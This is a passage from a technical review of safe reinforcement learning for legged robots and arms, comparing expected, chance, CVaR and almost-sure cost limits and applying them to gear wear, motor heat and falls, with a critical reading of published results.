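In the first row, small differences between episodes almost cancel out over the gear's life, and total wear is nearly always within 3% of the plan. The expected budget therefore controls the wear on an individual robot. In the last row, one episode in 10,000 may destroy the gear while the rest cause no wear. The average is the same, but the gear has a 63% chance of breaking during the 10,000 episodes and a 37% chance of finishing them with no wear.

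Small increments of wear are also easier to measure. If no episode causes more than twice the average wear, 400 test episodes estimate that average with a standard error of at most 5%. These episodes would probably not include any of the rare ones that destroy a gear.

An average of exactly 0.0001 is slightly too high, because about half of all gears would reach a total of 1 before the 10,000th episode. Lowering the budget by 3%, to 0.000097, reduces that share to about one in 700. A margin this small is enough only if the wear calculation is accurate.

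The robot also needs a separate total for each gear, because a sum over twelve joints could stay within its limit while one joint takes most of the wear and fails early. Wu and colleagues go further by dividing a tool into many small elements in simulation, applying Miner's rule to each, and taking the weakest element's remaining life as the tool's.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

A standard deviation of 1% means little if the predicted life is wrong by a factor of 40, as it was in Meijdam's bench test, though that error was on the safe side. An error in N affects every episode in the same direction, so running more episodes does not average it out. The same is true of heavier parcels or a rougher site, which raise the wear in every episode.

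Nominally identical parts also differ in how long they last. The lifetimes of Meijdam's three gearboxes, all driven by random voltages, had a standard deviation of about 9%. Three gearboxes are too few for a reliable estimate, but a 3% margin would clearly not cover a spread that large. A robot has only one gear in each position, so stronger gears can't compensate for a weak one.

Miner's rule also ignores the order of loads, since a sum comes out the same in any order. In real metal, a heavy load that starts a crack may make later light loads much more harmful than they would have been before it. Meijdam suspected a similar effect in the bench test, where damaged teeth may have sped up further damage to the gear.

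Finally, wear changes the robot. A worn joint may respond more weakly to the same command, so a policy that met its wear budget on a new robot may not meet it on an old one. LEO's behaviour drifted over time, so data from one session predicted a later session less well the further apart they were.

In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) weakened one to eight of the twelve joints of a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial quadruped. On flat ground, a policy trained only on a healthy robot had an average return of 12.4. Training on weakened joints raised this to 18.2, and adding an estimate of each joint's remaining strength, based on the last ten observations and actions, raised it to 36.1. Knowing the condition of each joint therefore helps. Their simulator assigns damage at random, but a real robot's damage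 depends partly on how its policy has used the joints. Modeling this would require carrying accumulated wear from one episode to the next as part of the state.

### Wear, heat and torque in recent robots

Recent systems reduce wear and heat mostly through reward penalties or limits at each time step. None of the systems described below sets an expected cost budget over a part's lifetime.

Wu and colleagues come closest. At the end of each successful episode, their simulated arm receives a reward based on the tool's remaining life, 1/D − 1, where D is the damage from that episode. In a task that involved pushing a 2 kg cylinder, the tool's average remaining life was 1.33 to 8.01 times as long as under a policy trained only on the task, depending on the tool. The method also prolonged tool life on a physical arm that repeated its task until the tool broke. Minimising the torque at the end of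 the arm instead worked less well, because a low torque can still put a high stress on a thin part of the tool.

Averaging remaining life is riskier than averaging damage, though. Suppose a policy causes damage of 0.001 in half its episodes and 0.1 in the other half. The remaining life is then 999 episodes in the first case and 9 in the second, which averages 504. But damage averages 0.0505 per episode, so the tool lasts only about 20 episodes. A reward for average remaining life can therefore favour an erratic policy over a steady one, and the reported improvements may overstate how much longer a tool would last in mixed use. An expected budget on D would avoid this problem.

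*SATA* (2025) gives a quadruped's policy a "fatigue" signal for each joint, partly to prevent excessive wear from long periods of high load. *GPO* (2026) adopts the same signal:

$$\zeta_t=0.95\,\big(\zeta_{t-1}+|\tau|\,\Delta t\big)$$

where τ is the joint's torque and Δt the length of a time step. Because of the factor 0.95, half of any load disappears from the signal within 14 steps. This resembles a tired muscle that recovers, and it may help to spread load between the legs. Metal does not recover, so the signal cannot show how much of a gear's life remains.

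Motor heat falls between these two cases because motors cool down, but may do so slowly. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra et al., 2026) studies the Go2, which shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. An extra 10 watts of heating raises a motor's temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by about 20 degrees in the long run. Training episodes last a few seconds, so if each one starts with cool motors, a policy could meet even a budget of zero for overheating with a gait that reliably shuts the robot down within half an hour.

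They therefore penalise the temperatures that the motors would eventually reach if the robot kept walking in the same way. The penalty concentrates on the hottest motors, because a low average doesn't help if one motor overheats. A Go2 carrying a 5 kg load shut down after 19 minutes when trained without this penalty. When trained with the penalty, it walked for 174 minutes until its battery was empty, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the limit.

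The comparison makes the method look a little better than it should. In simulation with the same load, the hottest predicted temperature was about 131 °C for the original policy, 80 °C with a simpler penalty on squared torque, and 72 °C with the new method. Ségas and colleagues did not report an endurance test of the simpler version on the robot, where it might also have avoided a shutdown.

Other groups let the policy observe motor temperatures. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a Unitree A1 carrying a 3 kg load walked for over 27 minutes without overheating, up from about 7. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) adds a second policy that corrects the first as the motors heat up, so the robot can still perform at its best while they are cool. In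 *Olaf* (2025), the neck motor of a robot modelled on an animated character reached 100 °C within 40 seconds without a thermal reward.

A controller can limit torque directly at each time step. In Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, a learned policy proposes joint movements for a six-legged robot, and a second controller calculates the torques, giving torque limits priority over following the policy. Such a limit complements a lifetime wear budget well, because it caps the load that a motor command can put on a gear, while the budget controls how those loads add up. The torque limit does not cap external loads on the gears when a foot strikes the ground or the robot falls.

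## Expected, per-episode, tail and almost-sure limits compared

A limit can apply to each time step, like a torque cap, or to a sum over many steps, like a wear budget. Because costs vary by chance between episodes, a designer must also choose whether to restrict the average cost over all episodes, the share of episodes that go badly, the average cost of the worst episodes, or the cost in every episode. Six limits are in common use. Here c_t is the cost at step t, C is the undiscounted episode cost, and the designer sets d, δ, a and ξ_t.

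| Limit | Requirement | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected budget | E[C] ≤ d | Any episode cost, if cheaper episodes offset it |
| Chance constraint | Pr(C > d) ≤ δ | Any cost at all in a share δ of episodes |
| CVaR | C averages at most d over the worst share a of episodes | Costs above d, if other episodes within that share offset them |
| Almost-sure budget | Pr(C ≤ d) = 1 | A cost of d in every episode |
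| Per-step limit in expectation | E[c_t] ≤ ξ_t at every step t | A violation at any step, if the same step is clean in enough other episodes |
| Per-step limit with probability one | Pr(c_t ≤ ξ_t) = 1 at every step t | A cost of ξ_t at every step of every episode |

If d is replaced with zero, the chance constraint limits the share of episodes with any violation, which is the usual way to constrain falls. A per-step limit that must hold with probability one suits graded quantities such as torque. If the cost can only be 0 or 1, this per-step limit forbids every violation when ξ_t is below 1 and forbids nothing otherwise.

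Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the standard formula for CVaR. Rewritten for the worst share a of episodes, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_a(C)=\min_{\nu}\left(\nu+\frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\right)$$

The minimising ν is the cost that separates the worst share a of outcomes from the rest, and the second term adds the average excess over ν within that share. With a = 1, CVaR is the mean cost. As a shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the highest possible cost.

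### Three policies with a budget of 25

Three policies from the discussion of averaging show how the limits differ. Each episode again has 1,000 steps, each with a cost of 0 or 1. The steady policy commits 25 violations in every episode. The rare-disaster policy commits a violation at every step in 2.5% of episodes and none in the rest. The frequent-burst policy commits 100 violations in 10% of episodes and none in the rest.

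| Requirement | Steady | Rare disaster | Frequent burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 25 | 25, passes | 25, passes | 10, passes |
| Worst tenth averages at most 25 | 25, passes | 250, fails | 100, fails |
| At most 5% of episodes cost more than 25 | 0%, passes | 2.5%, passes | 10%, fails |
| Every episode costs at most 25 | passes | fails | fails |
| At most 5% of episodes contain a violation | 100%, fails | 2.5%, passes | 10%, fails |
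| No violation at any step | fails | fails | fails |

All three policies meet the expected budget, but only the steady policy keeps the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes within 25. For the rare-disaster policy, that average is 250, because the worst tenth consists of its disasters (2.5% of all episodes) and clean episodes (7.5%).

The 5% chance constraint on exceeding 25 accepts the rare-disaster policy and rejects the frequent-burst policy, even though the frequent-burst policy has a lower mean cost and its worst episode costs only a tenth as much. This happens because a chance constraint limits how often episodes exceed the threshold, not by how much. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that once an episode has exceeded its budget, further costs don't affect the constraint, so the optimal policy has every incentive to keep taking costly actions that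 bring reward.

The steady policy satisfies even the almost-sure budget, although every one of its episodes contains violations. For this reason, Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider cumulative limits generally unsuitable for safety-critical uses. How much the violations matter depends on what the cost measures. Slightly high motor current for 25 steps in every episode may be harmless, but pressing against a person for 25 steps would not be.

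Whether a policy meets a per-step limit in expectation depends on when its violations occur. With ξ_t = 0.025 at every step, the rare-disaster policy passes, because each step is in violation in exactly 2.5% of episodes. The steady policy passes if its violations come at random times, and fails if they always come at the same 25 steps. Under this limit, a robot can't offset violations at one step with clean steps at another, but clean episodes can still offset disastrous ones.

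*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a stricter version that limits the expected cost at each step, given the robot's current state. This limit would catch a rare disaster as long as the state shows that one is under way.

### Which limits imply which

A policy that meets an almost-sure budget of d also meets a CVaR limit of d, and a policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets an expected budget of d. This is because the highest episode cost is at least the average over the worst tenth of episodes, which is at least the average over all episodes.

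A CVaR limit of d on the worst tenth of episodes also means that fewer than 10% of episodes cost more than d, since otherwise every episode in the worst tenth would cost more than d. It does not imply the 5% chance constraint. A policy that costs 26 in 9% of episodes and nothing in the rest averages 23.4 over its worst tenth, so it meets the CVaR limit but violates the chance constraint. The rare-disaster policy meets the chance constraint but violates the CVaR limit.

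The reasoning behind Markov's inequality also puts a ceiling on CVaR. If costs cannot be negative, the worst share a alone contributes a times its own average to the overall mean, so

$$d\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[C]\;\ge\;a\,\text{CVaR}_a(C)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \text{CVaR}_a(C)\;\le\;\frac{d}{a}$$

With d = 25, the worst tenth of episodes can have an average cost of at most 250, and the rare-disaster policy reaches this limit. For the worst 1% the limit is 2,500, which has no effect when an episode can cost at most 1,000. To keep the worst tenth's average to 25 by limiting only the mean, a designer would have to cut the budget to 2.5, which would also exclude the steady policy.

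A CVaR limit of 25 on the worst tenth of episodes makes disasters rarer but does not rule them out. At most one episode in 400 can cost 1,000, compared with one in 40 under the expected budget.

The survey by Wachi and colleagues proves three theorems about how such limits relate. One is the familiar bound that the chance of any violation is at most the expected undiscounted number of violations. This bound is useful only if that expected number is below 1.

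The other two theorems use the remaining budget, the part of d that an episode has not yet used. Because costs cannot be negative, the total stays within d exactly when no single cost exceeds the budget remaining at that step. An almost-sure budget is therefore a per-step limit that holds with probability one, with a threshold that falls as costs accumulate. A robot can use this equivalence in practice because it can add up its own costs as it goes.

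The corresponding theorem for averages is less helpful. It turns an expected budget into a limit on the expected cost at each step, but the threshold is the average remaining budget, which depends on the policy. No list of thresholds fixed in advance could replace the budget. Suppose the budget is 1 over two steps. A policy that costs 1 at the first step and 0 at the second meets it, and so does a policy that costs 0 and then 1. Thresholds that admit both policies must be at least 1 at each step, so they also admit a policy that costs 1 at both steps, for a total of 2.

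### Training against a chance constraint

Limiting the share of episodes in which a walking robot falls gives a poor training signal. Each episode of 1,000 steps yields only a single yes or no, so estimates of the gradient vary widely. A limit on an expected count is easier to learn from, but it can be far stricter than the designer intended.

Chen and Paternain propose a compromise that counts unsafe windows, where a window is N + 1 consecutive steps and is unsafe if it contains any violation. With N = 0, the number of unsafe windows is the number of violations. If one window covers the entire episode, the number is 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability of any violation. They prove that, for every window length, if the expected number of unsafe windows is at most δ, the probability of any violation is also at most δ.

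They also argue that longer windows bring the method closer to the chance constraint, but with this threshold it does not get steadily closer. A single violation in the middle of a 1,000-step episode makes one window unsafe if N = 0 and 500 windows unsafe if N = 499. The limit therefore allows such violations only one five-hundredth as often with N = 499 as with N = 0, and it loosens again as the window grows to the full episode.

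Chen and Paternain's algorithm avoids the problem. It adds a bonus λ to the reward at each step that completes a safe window, and raises or lowers λ according to whether enough entire episodes are safe. The window length then only determines how long the robot goes without its bonus after a violation. On six simulated tasks with a ball and a car, they report a better balance of reward and safety than with either extreme.

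### Why a zero budget is hard to learn

When costs are non-negative, an expected budget of exactly zero is equivalent to banning every violation, as *AutoCost* (2023) notes. The standard training methods can be applied to this strictest limit, but they work badly when the budget is zero.

A Lagrangian method lowers its penalty λ only when average cost is below the budget d, so with d = 0, λ never falls. An untrained robot commits many violations, which raise λ, and it stays high for the rest of training. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem. For a fixed policy, the best λ between zero and some maximum is zero while mean cost is below the budget, and it jumps to the maximum once mean cost is above. Under a zero budget, the best λ is the maximum whenever mean cost is positive.

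There may be no finite penalty λ large enough to eliminate falls. Suppose a robot that walks faster earns more but falls more often, and its average reward is 5 + 10√p when its probability of falling in an episode is p. With a penalty of λ per fall, the average reward minus the penalty is highest at p = 25/λ², which is above zero for every finite λ. The robot falls in 1% of episodes when λ is 50 and in 0.01% when λ is 500.

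The usual guarantee that a finite penalty is enough requires Slater's condition, which is that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. *Online Learning under Budget and ROI Constraints via Weak Adaptivity* (2023), which studies a related class of problems, proves that with high probability the penalty λ stays below 2/α, where α measures this room. At a zero budget α is zero, because no policy can have a negative cost, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A finite penalty is still enough in problems with finitely many states and actions. For the parcel robot that chose between a safe and a fast route, any λ above 50 prevents all falls.

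Some training methods cannot use a limit of zero. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* calls a zero limit challenging in a random environment and uses a fairly small value instead. Its algorithm adds log(d − average cost) to the training objective, where d is the limit, so the objective drops steeply as the average cost approaches d. If d = 0, the logarithm is always undefined because the average cost is never negative.

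Zhang and colleagues report that with a limit near zero, the robot often either stops improving or still incurs costs. The robot has many chances to break the limit in an episode of thousands of steps, and it is hard to tell which action was at fault. They instead require the expected discounted future cost to be at most 0.1 in every state the robot visits. With a discount factor of 0.99, this limit excludes any action that is certain to lead to a violation within about 229 steps, but it still allows a 10% chance of an immediate violation.

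A small positive budget can also fail. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a controller decides how long to wait before its next update. With a budget of 0.01, a Lagrangian method's violation rate on a simulated pendulum was 8% at its best point in training and 43% at the end, with very large differences between runs. On a simulated quadrotor, the rates were 35% and 59%. A rival method that overrides unsafe actions had no violations, by construction.

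Many comparisons still use a cost budget of 25. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) gave that budget to every baseline except one, which enforces zero cost by design. A method held to zero will normally earn less reward than one allowed 25 violations, so a difference in reward between them is weak evidence of which algorithm is better.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

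Training a robot to meet an almost-sure budget above zero is easier if the robot's state includes the remaining budget, as it does in the methods of Castellano and colleagues and Sootla and colleagues.

1. At the start of an episode, the remaining budget z equals d. The policy receives z along with its sensor readings.
2. After each step, the cost comes off the budget. With a discount factor γ, the update is

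$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d$$

3. The policy chooses its next action from the sensor readings and z together, so it can act boldly with a large remainder and carefully with a small one.
4. If z drops below zero, the episode has overspent. Castellano and colleagues forbid any action that could lead there. Sootla and colleagues replace the normal reward with a large penalty for as long as z is negative.

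The counting policy in Castellano and colleagues' two-action example works this way. Once the state includes the budget and the reward penalizes overspending, no separate constraint remains, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. Sootla and colleagues implement the method as a wrapper around the simulator and leave the algorithm unchanged. Their experiments with this method set γ to 1, so the budget update is plain subtraction.

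In theory, the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite, so any policy with a finite average penalty stays within the limit with probability one. A computer needs a finite penalty, which means the best policy may risk exceeding the budget if the extra reward is large enough. For example, if exceeding the budget carries a total penalty of 1,000 units of reward and a risky manoeuvre earns an extra 5, the best policy includes the manoeuvre as long as it has at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding the budget.

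Making the penalty very large does not solve the problem either. On a simulated double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0 to 100 per step reduced the number of outlying episodes, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced additional outliers. They attribute this to numerical problems, since ordinary costs in that task lie between zero and one.

The robot needs to see its remaining budget. When Sootla and colleagues hid it but kept the penalty, the double-pendulum policy became overcautious, left much of the budget unused and did its task considerably worse. Hiding it did little harm on a simpler pendulum that always started near the same position, because the budget left at each step was similar in every episode.

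One policy can also handle several budgets, because the budget is only a starting value. A policy trained with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 stayed within limits of 40 and 80 more reliably than one trained only at 60. This could be useful for limiting gear wear, since a robot could start each episode with the gear's remaining life as its budget instead of a fresh allowance.

The method does not prevent overspending during training. Sootla and colleagues did not treat several constraints at once, but *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, includes a version of the method that tracks the remaining budget for each kind of cost separately.

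### The smallest budget that is enough

To forbid actions that could lead to overspending, the robot has to know which ones those are. Castellano and colleagues calculate the minimal budget k(s, a), the smallest remainder with which the robot can take action a in state s and still be certain never to overspend. For a damage signal of 0 or 1, it satisfies

$$k(s,a)=\max_{s'\ \text{possible}}\Big[\text{damage}(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k(s',a')\Big]$$

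The damage term is 1 if damage can occur on the way to the next state s′, and 0 otherwise. The maximum represents the worst outcome that could follow the action, and the minimum represents the robot's best choice after that. The algorithm starts with all values at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

Suppose a robot at the top of a building can go down by a ramp or by stairs. On the ramp it may scuff a leg once, which is 1 unit of damage, so the ramp needs a budget of 1. On the stairs it usually gets down unharmed, but it may slip onto a ledge and take 1 unit of damage, then take another climbing down from there, so the stairs need a budget of 2. The robot may use either route with 2 units left, but must take the ramp with only 1.

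Under an almost-sure limit, a slip on the stairs counts the same whether it happens on every second attempt or once in a million, so the robot only has to learn which outcomes are possible. Castellano and colleagues show that this takes far fewer trials than estimating the probabilities precisely. By their formula, though, a problem with 100 states and four actions still needs about 15,900 trials of each action in each state for 99% confidence, if every possible outcome has a chance of at least one in 1,000. If some outcomes have a chance of one in a million, it needs 15.9 million. When the rare outcome is a broken leg, only a simulator can supply that many trials, and the simulator has to include that outcome.

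With no cost budget left, the robot at the top of the building has no permitted route. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as the biggest difficulty with limits that must hold at every step. They assume that some policy always stays within the threshold by a margin, and that an emergency stop can return the robot to its start state from anywhere. Their algorithm takes only actions whose estimated cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, fits within the current threshold. If no action qualifies, it triggers the stop and penalises the action that led to that state.

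The guarantee holds with high probability rather than probability one, because the cost estimates may be wrong. An emergency stop is a reasonable assumption for a wheeled robot with a person nearby, but a humanoid that has begun to topple has no equivalent.

### Pushes and slips without an upper bound

The minimal budget also illustrates a basic objection to almost-sure limits, which is that they rule out even negligible risks. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 steps on a wet floor in each episode, and every step carries some chance of a slip. The robot could slip at every step, so the minimal budget is 1,000, however small the chance of each slip. If that chance is 0.1% and slips are independent, the robot slips once per episode on average. It still fails an almost-sure budget of 25, even though the probability of more than 25 slips is below one in 10^27.

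Control engineers meet the same problem when a robot has to stay inside a safe region. They often model disturbances with a normal distribution, and *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that such disturbances have no absolute bound. Suppose a quadruped can withstand any sideways push of up to five standard deviations and receives an independent push at each of 50 steps a second. Each push has a probability of about 0.00000057 of exceeding that limit. The chance of at least one such push is 0.06% in a 20-second episode, 10% in an hour and 64% in ten hours. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) explains that a constant risk at every step makes a guarantee for unlimited time impossible.

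One could reply that real disturbances are bounded, since a person can push only so hard. If the designer knows the largest possible push, and the robot can withstand it in every state it visits, safety with probability one is attainable. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats this as a special case and describes safety with probability one as generally unachievable under unbounded noise. Even with a known bound, a robot that prepares for the hardest possible push may hardly move. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues that known bounds are uncommon in practice and lead to overly conservative controllers.

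The mathematics is also easy to get wrong. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes a 2021 theorem that was supposed to guarantee safety with probability one for systems with random disturbances. The paper gives a counterexample and derives a modified condition that does guarantee it. It also discusses how such guarantees rely on unbounded control, which real motors can't provide because their torque is limited.

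The other reply is to accept a small probability of failure over a stated period. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) takes this route because invariance with probability one is so difficult to ensure. The requirement is

$$\Pr\big(\text{the robot leaves the safe region within }N\text{ steps of starting at }x\big)\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

This chance constraint applies to each start state x separately, so easy starts cannot offset hard ones. It is usually the more realistic choice for a walking robot, but the designer still has to choose N to match how long the robot will work.

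### Misleading names in robot papers

Constraint names do not always match these definitions. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* uses "probabilistic constraints" to keep legged robots from undesirable events, such as touching the ground with the body. The formula limits the probability that a given step is undesirable, so it is not a chance constraint on episodes. In training it becomes a discounted expected budget of D/(1 − γ), where D is the stated probability. With D = 0.01, a robot could touch the ground with its body on ten steps out of 1,000 in every episode and still meet the constraint.

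The joint limits in the same paper are looser still, because a joint outside its permitted range adds only one divided by the number of joints to the cost. On a robot with 12 joints, a limit of 0.01 would let one joint exceed its torque range on 12% of steps if the others never did. Averaging across joints could therefore hide the one that is about to fail.

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) trained Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs, to stand up. Two of their five training constraints set a target probability of 0, one for falls and the other for contact between the body and the floor. In simulation with all five constraints, the body still touched the floor during 0.6% of the task, averaged over ten runs. With only the constraints on final pose and falls, the figure was 0.5%, so the contact constraint made no visible difference in the full set,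 although adding it to those two alone lowered the figure to 0.1%. The real robot still stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried.

Ishihara and colleagues also define an "episode probability constraint", which they describe as limiting the probability of an event during an episode. But their derivation shows that it limits the discounted share of time steps in which the event occurs. A limit of 1% therefore permits the event in every episode, as long as it takes up at most about 1% of the discounted time.

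Sootla and colleagues describe policies as safe with probability one, or almost surely, on the pendulum task because no test episode exceeded the budget. They tested each policy on 100 episodes, and a policy that exceeds the budget in 3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of passing such a test. Their CVaR notation is also easy to misread. They set α to 0.01 to approximate an almost-sure limit, which makes sense if α is the share of worst episodes being averaged. In their printed formula, however, that share is 1 − α, so 0.01 would average the worst 99% of episodes and give almost the plain mean.

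### Matching the limit to the harm

Zhang and colleagues recommend cumulative limits for quantities such as total energy consumption and per-step limits for avoiding accidents and damage. A cumulative limit suits energy because the robot can use its battery's charge at any time, as long as the total stays within capacity. But "damage" is too broad a category for per-step limits alone, because it includes gear wear, which adds up over a robot's life much as energy use does. A per-step limit is better suited to a command that would overload a motor, because the controller can reject that command when it is issued.

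Falls fit neither group well. The robot's controller can't block a fall the way it can block a torque command, and an expected per-step limit would have to be as small as the one violation in 100,000 steps calculated earlier for a 1% target. A chance constraint can directly limit the probability of a fall over the robot's planned working life, and a CVaR limit on impact force can be added to make the falls that do happen less severe.

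Stricter limits also reduce reward. Wachi and colleagues say in their survey that almost-sure limits usually achieve more safety and less reward than limits on averages, and that the choice depends on the application. Sootla and colleagues concede that their own almost-sure limit can be too restrictive for some uses. Giving up reward would make little sense if the only risk were a scuffed casing, but it may well be worthwhile for a humanoid that works next to people.

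## How costs were spread across episodes in published tests

An expected cost budget permits rare episodes with very high costs, but trained policies don't necessarily produce them. Checking whether they do requires the cost of every test episode, and most papers publish only the mean. Tetteh and Fleming measured how costs were spread for five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with the usual budget of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout every time, and averaged the ten highest costs to get the CVaR of the worst tenth.

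All five algorithms, CPO, FOCOPS and three Lagrangian methods (SAC-Lag, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag), are designed to limit mean cost. FOCOPS has the same goal as CPO but uses simpler calculations. In PointGoal1, a small simulated robot drives to one goal after another while avoiding hazards. PointGoal2 is a harder version, and in PointButton1 the robot must press the correct button.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Average of worst tenth | Worst tenth's share of all cost |
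|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lag | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lag | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lag | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
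| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lag | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

The last column is a tenth of the worst-tenth average divided by the mean. It would be 10% if every episode cost the same.

### Policies that met the mean budget

The worst tenth of episodes had average costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine rows, the mean cost was also over budget, at roughly two to three and a half times the limit, so a designer who checked only the mean would have rejected all eight. These eight rows show that the algorithms often fail to enforce their own constraint. They are not strong evidence that the constraint itself permits too much, because the algorithms didn't meet it.

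Only CPO on PointGoal1 met the mean budget of 25. Its mean cost was 19 and its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, so the other 90% averaged less than 6. These figures combine three training runs, so the mean for one run could have exceeded 25.

Costs were even more uneven on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, had a mean cost of 20 across all episodes and 204 across the worst tenth. They report the ratio as 10.2, which must be due to rounding because the maximum possible is 10, and a mean of 20.4 would also appear as 20. Nearly all the cost therefore fell in the worst tenth, and the other episodes averaged less than 0.2. SAC-Lag's costs were lower but similarly concentrated, with a mean of 8 across all episodes and 76 across the worst tenth.

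In these three results, the worst episodes were much worse than the mean cost suggests, but none of the policies did its task. CPO had a return of 2.9 on PointGoal1, where three other algorithms exceeded 25, and both PointPush1 policies had a return of about zero. No navigation result in these tests combines good performance, a mean cost within budget and terrible worst episodes. That combination would worry a robot's owner most, because it can't be detected from average return and average cost alone.

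### Attempts to repair the tail

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within budget, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. The runs used four kinds of constraint:

- Thirteen runs trained a network to predict coming violations and used it to decide, state by state, how much to pursue reward.
- Four runs added the remaining budget to the state, as Sootla and colleagues do.
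- Twelve runs kept an ordinary cost critic but set the penalty λ from the spread of costs in the ten most recent training episodes. Some used the worst tenth of those ten, which is a single episode.
- Nine runs trained a critic to predict 32 quantiles of future cost in each situation, and penalised actions by the highest ones.

None of the repairs worked. On PointGoal1, return fell towards zero as the penalties grew, but the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. Plain TRPO-Lag had a cost of 110 in its worst tenth and a return of 25.7, so the repairs made the robots both less useful and less safe. On PointButton1, both kinds of constraint tested kept return near zero and left the cost of the worst episodes at 8 to 17 times the budget.

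A robot that gives up on its task can still incur such costs. One likely reason is that a robot that stops inside a hazard incurs a cost at every remaining step. This would fit Tetteh and Fleming's plots, in which the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated violations over long stretches.

The negative result is less conclusive than it seems from the 38 failures. Each configuration was trained only once, and the comparison after training covers 17 PointGoal1 policies, one of them trained without any constraint. Each run also lasted only a million steps, and other researchers have done much better on PointGoal1 with ten million.

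### Why speed limits were easier

Results were far better on the same paper's four speed-limited locomotion tasks. OQ-SAC, which penalises the highest quarter of predicted future costs, kept the cost of the worst tenth of episodes within 25 in every training run on three of the tasks. On the fourth, Walker2d, it did so in four of five runs and reached 28.3 in the other.

Focusing on the highest costs was unnecessary on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where this was tested. With a penalty on the predicted mean cost instead, the worst tenth of episodes still stayed within budget in every run. Hopper's average return was also higher with this penalty, at 1,246 against 877, but returns varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

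Training with a lower mean budget also kept the worst episodes within the limit. SAC-Lag far exceeded the standard budget of 25 on HalfCheetah, with a mean cost of 308 overall and 597 in the worst tenth of episodes. When it was trained with a budget of 10, the worst tenth stayed within 25, but this result comes from a single run, and the return was 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC. A mean of 10 guarantees only that the worst tenth averages at most 100, so the tail must have been easy to control on this task.

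Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail of the cost distribution is controllable when the robot can often produce safe, high-return episodes. Under OQ-SAC, every HalfCheetah episode and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes were within budget, with median returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

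This explanation is plausible. A robot that runs just below a speed limit is safe in every episode and loses little reward, whereas a robot that must avoid hazards has to find a safe route again in each new layout. But the explanation is a weak way to predict which tasks are controllable, because it relies on how often policies were safe after training, and a policy with 99.5% safe, high-return episodes has almost solved the problem already. All the successes were also in locomotion and all the failures in navigation, so any other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. The paper acknowledges this and describes the pattern as an association.

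They tried to separate the explanations by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

More hazards generally meant higher costs in the worst tenth of episodes, but no setting passed, so the test could not show where a controllable task becomes uncontrollable. The first two rows show why the share of unsafe episodes is not a sufficient measure. With one hazard, 10 of 100 episodes exceeded the budget, and those 10 had an average cost of 41. With two hazards, only 6 exceeded it, but those 6 must have averaged at least 177 for the worst tenth to average 116.

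### Methods that act on the tail

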